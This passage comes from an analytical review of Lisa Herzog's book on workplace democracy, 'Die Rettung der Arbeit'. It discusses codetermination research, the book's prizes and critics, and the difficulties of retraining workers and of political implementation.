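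A larger difficulty is that Coase compared firms, which include cooperatives, with markets. He did not compare firms run by managers with firms run by their workers. If digital technology makes it cheaper to find, hire and check people, a company may replace its employees with freelancers on a platform, who have less say than the employees did. Cheaper coordination can lead to this just as easily as to the outcome Herzog wants.

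The calculation also leaves out conflicts of interest, which is Müller-Jentsch's main objection to her use of Coase. Suppose the 200 workers vote on new software that would save the owners 400,000 euros a year and cost ten people their jobs. The vote still costs only 500 euros, but the owners and the ten people want opposite things, and the other 190 may side with either. Owners who expect to lose such votes will prefer hierarchy even if voting is free. The sociologist Stefan Kühl (2015) asks how owners can get their way against everyone else in an emergency. He also notes that the idea of the democratic firm returns every ten to fifteen years. Management consultants were announcing the destruction of hierarchy in the early 1990s, well before anyone could vote by app.

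Technology also makes it easier for managers to control workers. The same network that lets workers vote can record how long each of them takes over every task, which once required a supervisor. Sturn, in *Digital transformation, cooperatives, and the perspectives of workplace democracy*, expects digital technology to make labour contracts more complete, leaving less for the two sides to settle later. But he thinks firms can only redesign jobs well if workers take part. Herzog concedes that people with power over others can use the new technology to control them, and concludes that workers must have a say in how it is used.

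Falling communication costs therefore weaken an argument against workplace democracy, but Herzog's reasons for supporting it are different. She thinks that people committed to democratic principles should apply them at work too. She also argues that in a global economy, parliaments can impose only some of the necessary rules from outside, so the people inside firms have to set the rest. According to Hipp, Herzog also believes that hierarchies weaken initiative and provide less control than people think.

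### From codetermination to elected boards

Herzog's boldest proposal in the 2019 interview is that the workforce, or at least its representatives, should elect the executive board. She also wants firms to be more open about pay, and expects elected executives to find it hard to defend current pay gaps. She thinks workers should help decide how their performance is measured and be able to collectively refuse to have certain things measured. Otherwise, she warns, firms will judge people by whatever is easy to count, and staff will exhaust themselves trying to improve those numbers. She also supports cooperatives.

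German codetermination already covers part of this. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers have a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the executives. In larger companies they have half, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote in a tie. Under Herzog's proposal, shareholders could no longer outvote the staff on who runs the company.

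Her demand for a say over measurement is closer to existing law. Where there is a works council, management already needs its agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. But most private-sector employees in Germany have no works council, so they lack even this right.

Herzog writes that codetermination has proved itself historically. The economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found that its effects on workers and firms were either zero or small and positive. They also compared countries before and after reforms since the 1960s and found no effect on the economy as a whole. In an earlier study with Jörg Heining, Jäger and Schoefer examined a 1994 German reform that freed newly founded smaller stock corporations from having to reserve a third of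 their supervisory board seats for workers. Companies still bound by the rule did not pay noticeably higher wages, but they invested more.

These findings count against the prediction that worker representatives will ruin firms. They also count slightly against Herzog, who expects large benefits from giving workers more say. One explanation that Jäger, Noy and Schoefer offer is that existing laws give workers little real authority. If so, elected boards might have much larger effects, but we could infer little about whether those effects would be good from evidence that today's codetermination is harmless.

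### Does a say at work make better citizens?

Herzog also hopes that democratic firms would strengthen democracy outside the workplace. She told Goddar that people who cannot contribute at work probably carry this experience into the rest of their lives. A survey showing that workers with more say are also more active in politics would not prove that one causes the other, because confident people may speak up everywhere.

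The psychologists Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck avoided this problem in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice* (2020). They randomly assigned work groups in a Chinese factory and at an American university to hold a 20-minute meeting once a week for six weeks, in which the supervisor spoke less and encouraged the others to speak. A month later, these workers were less authoritarian, more critical of authority in society and more willing to take part in political decisions than those in the comparison groups.

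This is good evidence for Herzog's conjecture, although being willing to take part is not the same as voting or joining a party. It supports her proposals for company law less strongly, because the supervisors in the experiment kept all their powers and only listened more, which any firm could arrange without electing its board.

The philosopher Axel Honneth, who edited a 2014 collection on the value of markets with Herzog, makes a related argument in *Der arbeitende Souverän* ("The Working Sovereign", 2023). He starts from a point that theorists of democracy have largely ignored, that the citizens who are supposed to govern spend much of their lives at work. As Vogel (2023) summarises it in *Im Maschinenraum sozialer Normen*, good work makes for good democracy because people of every background can meet at work as citizens. Honneth recommends a compulsory year of social service, more cooperatives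 and stronger labour rights.

Vogel sympathises but wonders whether this picture still fits a time when firms are short of workers and many people want to spend less of their lives at work. He also fears that working citizens will use every democratic means to put their own prosperity before the interests of future generations. Herzog wants work to become both more participatory and more sustainable, but if the staff of a profitable, polluting factory had to choose between their jobs and the climate, they might well elect a board that promised to keep it open.

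## How was the book received in Germany and abroad?

Reviewers mostly shared Herzog's aims but disagreed about how fully a short book for general readers must explain how to achieve them. The 222-page *Die Rettung der Arbeit* appeared in spring 2019 and had won two prizes by the autumn. In January 2020 Goddar wrote that it had been at the centre of public debate for months. Herzog had helped to put it there by writing a column for Die Zeit, appearing on radio and television, and joining the debate about where the German Greens should go next. At a symposium of the federal research ministry, she told 250 academics that they should contribute to society instead of chasing citation counts.

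### Two prizes and a jibe

The Philosophicum Lech, an annual philosophy conference in the Austrian Alps, gave the book its Tractatus prize for philosophical essays, which is worth 25,000 euros and privately funded. The jurors were the Swiss philosopher Barbara Bleisch, the German writer and former publisher Michael Krüger and the Austrian journalist Thomas Vašek. They looked for original ideas, good writing and a relevant topic. Bleisch said at the ceremony that people accuse practical philosophy either of being remote from practice or of giving up its critical distance, and that Herzog had found a middle way (Philosophicum Lech, 2019). She called it a book "that we need now" and said it defends freedom, self-determination and mutual recognition.

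Vašek was probably a sympathetic reader. He had published *Work-Life-Bullshit* six years earlier, and described it in the Austrian magazine Report (2013) as a defence of work against constant complaints about its demands. The organisers' press release once mistakenly gives the title of Herzog's book as *Die Verteidigung der Arbeit* ("The Defence of Work").

The second award, the Deutscher Preis für Philosophie und Sozialethik, came with 100,000 euros. The jury honoured *Die Rettung der Arbeit* together with Herzog's 2014 book on liberalism, although Müller-Jentsch treats the award as a prize for the newer book alone. In the Max Uwe Redler Stiftung's *Begründung der Preisvergabe an Prof. Dr. Lisa Herzog* (2019), the jury praises her accessible prose, her knowledge of the history of ideas and her use of social science. It also likes that she looks for political solutions as well as criticising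 capitalism. The jury finds a realistic view of what politics can do in the newer book, and a case for soft interventions and incentives.

Müller-Jentsch is less impressed and finds the book rather lightweight compared with Elizabeth Anderson's. He scoffs that a book that promises rescue, hurts nobody and comes from a younger philosopher attracts prize-giving institutions that don't want to hurt anyone either, as a light attracts moths.

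Herzog's age has no bearing on the quality of her arguments, but the jury's remark about soft interventions gives the rest of the jibe some support. That description fits only part of what she wants, however. She also wants staff to elect the board, which shareholders would hardly call a soft intervention. Either the book presents this idea more gently than Herzog did in her interview that year, or the jury and its critic both passed over it.

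### Lightweight or accessible?

Müller-Jentsch, an emeritus professor of sociology in Bochum writing for specialists in industrial relations, caught a mistake that many of them would notice. Herzog calls Frederick Taylor the father of assembly-line production, but that was Henry Ford. Even a philosopher who has "arrived", Müller-Jentsch adds, would do well to consult out-of-the-way original sources now and then. The mistake does not damage her argument, but Taylor's actual contribution would have supported it better. Taylor wanted managers to work out the best way of doing each task and workers to follow their instructions, which is the kind of hierarchy Herzog wants to overcome.

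Some of the difference in weight between the two books comes from their form and material. Anderson's began as two lectures at Princeton and includes comments by four other scholars and her reply. She gives drastic examples, such as some American employers' refusal to let people use the toilet during working hours, which leads many to wear nappies on the job. Müller-Jentsch cannot imagine this in a German firm. Herzog writes for a country where employees already have far more rights, though she warns that this is no reason for national arrogance. She has fewer scandals to report and has to persuade readers that a fairly good system should become much more democratic.

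Despite his mockery, Müller-Jentsch credits Herzog, like Anderson before her, with making conditions at work a subject of political theory. He places both in a debate about "workplace republicanism". Republicans in this sense hold that people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person uses it kindly. Liberal theorists had long applied such concerns to the state but overlooked employers.

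Hipp judges the book by what it does for the public. Herzog writes in her acknowledgements that scholars who write for a wide audience risk their reputation, because they may simplify too much or be misunderstood. Hipp thinks the risk was worth taking, and recommends the book as a guide to bringing research to people outside universities. She is a sociologist of work herself, so her disagreement with Müller-Jentsch isn't simply one between disciplines. But she mostly retells Herzog's arguments and hardly tests them, so her praise is good evidence that the book explains its subject well and weaker evidence that its proposals would work.

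The sociology website Soziopolis also reviewed the book, under the title *Rettung ist keine Lösung* (2019) ("Rescue Is No Solution").

### Reading the book in lockdown

Hipp wrote in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, which she saw as a foretaste of a digital working world. Many employees could suddenly work from home. At first they enjoyed saving time on commuting, she writes, but after a few days some longed for their usual routine, their colleagues and the journey home that separates work from family.

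This seems to confirm Herzog's view of the workplace as a social space, and it extends the evidence from cashiers to office workers. But as in Marienthal, people lost several things at once. Lockdowns closed cafés and sports clubs as well as offices, so people may have missed company of any kind.

Hipp also notes that the German state paid part of the lost wages of workers whose firms had cut their hours, supported the self-employed and offered interest-free loans, and that citizens applauded and asked for more. She wonders why the state should not play the same role in digital change. She adds that the European Union was acting energetically too, although many had expected the nation states to take over.

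The example counts against the belief that governments are powerless. It is less helpful as a model, because the German measures were meant to preserve existing jobs through an interruption. Once software has taken over a bookkeeper's tasks, she has no job to return to. Employers also had good reason to welcome wage support, which let them keep trained staff at public expense, but would have much less reason to welcome a law that gave those staff power over them.

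Hipp also drew darker parallels. Because robots do not fall ill, she expected firms to automate faster, perhaps even in care and hospitality, where personal contact had seemed unavoidable. More people were also offering their labour on online platforms, presumably often without a minimum wage or colleagues. Herzog returned to the subject in a later book, *Pandemie und Arbeit* ("Pandemic and Work"). According to the bookseller READO, she argues that the virus reminded people that they are social beings at work too.

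### Starting again at fifty-five

Hanser advertised the book to publishers abroad under the English title *Saving Work*, citing its "important suggestions for better public policy". Peter Huijzer translated it into Dutch as *De toekomst van werk* ("The Future of Work"). The bookshop Hoeksteen Boekhandel promotes the Dutch edition with a line it credits to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which calls the book a fiery plea for a social, fair and inclusive working world. Because this is a single sentence chosen for advertising, it doesn't show whether the newspaper's reviewer also had doubts.

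Herder published the Spanish translation, *La salvación del trabajo. Un llamamiento político*, in Barcelona in 2025. A sociologist who reviewed it in Spain liked its cautious optimism but found it too cheerful about people who have to change occupation. Herzog questions whether careers must always be linear, and suggests that breaks could help people fit work around family and the stages of life. The reviewer objects that 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds do not start again on the same terms, and that a new beginning can be a step down.

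Herzog enlivens her arguments with Tom Wolfe's *The Bonfire of the Vanities* and Arthur Miller's *All My Sons*. The reviewer suggests adding a crime novel by Pierre Lemaitre. Its hero, a 57-year-old former head of human resources, has been out of work for four years when an employer draws him into a perverse game.

A simple calculation supports the objection. Someone who begins a two-year course at 25 and retires at 67 has 40 years to use it, while someone who begins at 55 has only ten. An employer deciding whether to pay for the course will make the same calculation, as will a bank if the student needs a loan. Opening universities to all ages, as Herzog proposes, would admit older students but would not lengthen their careers. The state would probably have to pay for most of a 55-year-old's retraining and perhaps make up some of the lost salary.

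But the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed American occupations suggests that 25-year-olds no longer have it easy either. Older workers suffer more if they lose a job, but younger ones may now have more trouble getting their first. Herzog hopes that people can treat a break as an opportunity, but for both groups that depends on someone being willing to hire them afterwards.

The reviewer also thinks Herzog mentions retraining in several places without developing the idea. The American sociologist Richard Sennett had already described workers in the United States who retrain at least three times in their lives, and concluded that nobody owns a skill for good. If repeated retraining becomes normal in Europe, a single second chance at university will not be enough.

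### Who is supposed to do it?

The most common objection concerns how to get from the present to the working world Herzog wants. Müller-Jentsch quotes her promise of concrete approaches to a just and democratic world of work, but thinks she delivers a beautiful vision without explaining how to achieve it politically or against whose resistance. The reviewer in Spain doubts that firms will become more democratic while pay, contracts and chances of promotion remain poor, and says that many small and medium-sized firms focus mainly on short-term profits. The reviewer also asks how new forms of work will affect unions and how technology workers can bargain collectively.

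The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that workers such as the Luddites smashed machines largely to bargain with their employers, and that doing so taught them the habit of solidarity. If he was right, the Luddites were a group with a shared interest and some means of putting pressure on their employers, and Herzog's programme still needs such a group.

Legislators could draft Herzog's proposals for elected boards, a say over how firms measure performance, and conditions for access to the European market, so the charge that she names only goals is too sweeping. She is much vaguer about who would fight for these measures. A short political appeal can partly be excused for addressing citizens in general and leaving them to choose their allies, but the readers it convinces still need to know whether to join a union, found a cooperative or vote differently.

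In her conversation with Goddar, Herzog seems to expect a good deal from changing how people think. She says that anyone who wants to change institutions for good has to understand the inherited values that shaped them. She considers looking for ways to put principles into practice part of her research. At the time, she was asking how institutions could stay closer to the values and purposes they are supposed to serve, which she calls democratic "functionalism". In a hospital, for example, this might mean asking whether managers' targets help patients recover.

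Herzog told Goddar that she had expected, and even hoped, that the financial crisis would change the growth-centred economics taught at universities, but that this hope was largely in vain. If a crisis on that scale could not change a way of thinking, a better argument is unlikely to do so unless people with some power take it up. When she accepted the Tractatus prize in Lech, Herzog admitted that she was still wondering how a society could give equal recognition to people who do completely different kinds of work.

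She has kept working on both ideas and institutions. A 2024 paper with M. K. Li and T. Llaguno, listed by the University of Groningen, contrasts Daoist and economic ways of imagining work. Its title refers to Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text who keeps his knife sharp by cutting where the joints allow. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lisa Herzog*, Harvard University Press published her book *The Democratic Marketplace: How a More Equal Economy Can Save Our Political Ideals* in 2025.

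German history illustrates some of the resistance that Müller-Jentsch has in mind. When the Bundestag gave workers half the supervisory board seats in large companies in 1976, companies and employers' associations challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court. The court upheld it in 1979, partly because shareholders kept the final say. Elected boards would take that final say away, so their supporters would have to win in court as well as in parliament, and they would need unions or a party willing to pursue the matter for years.
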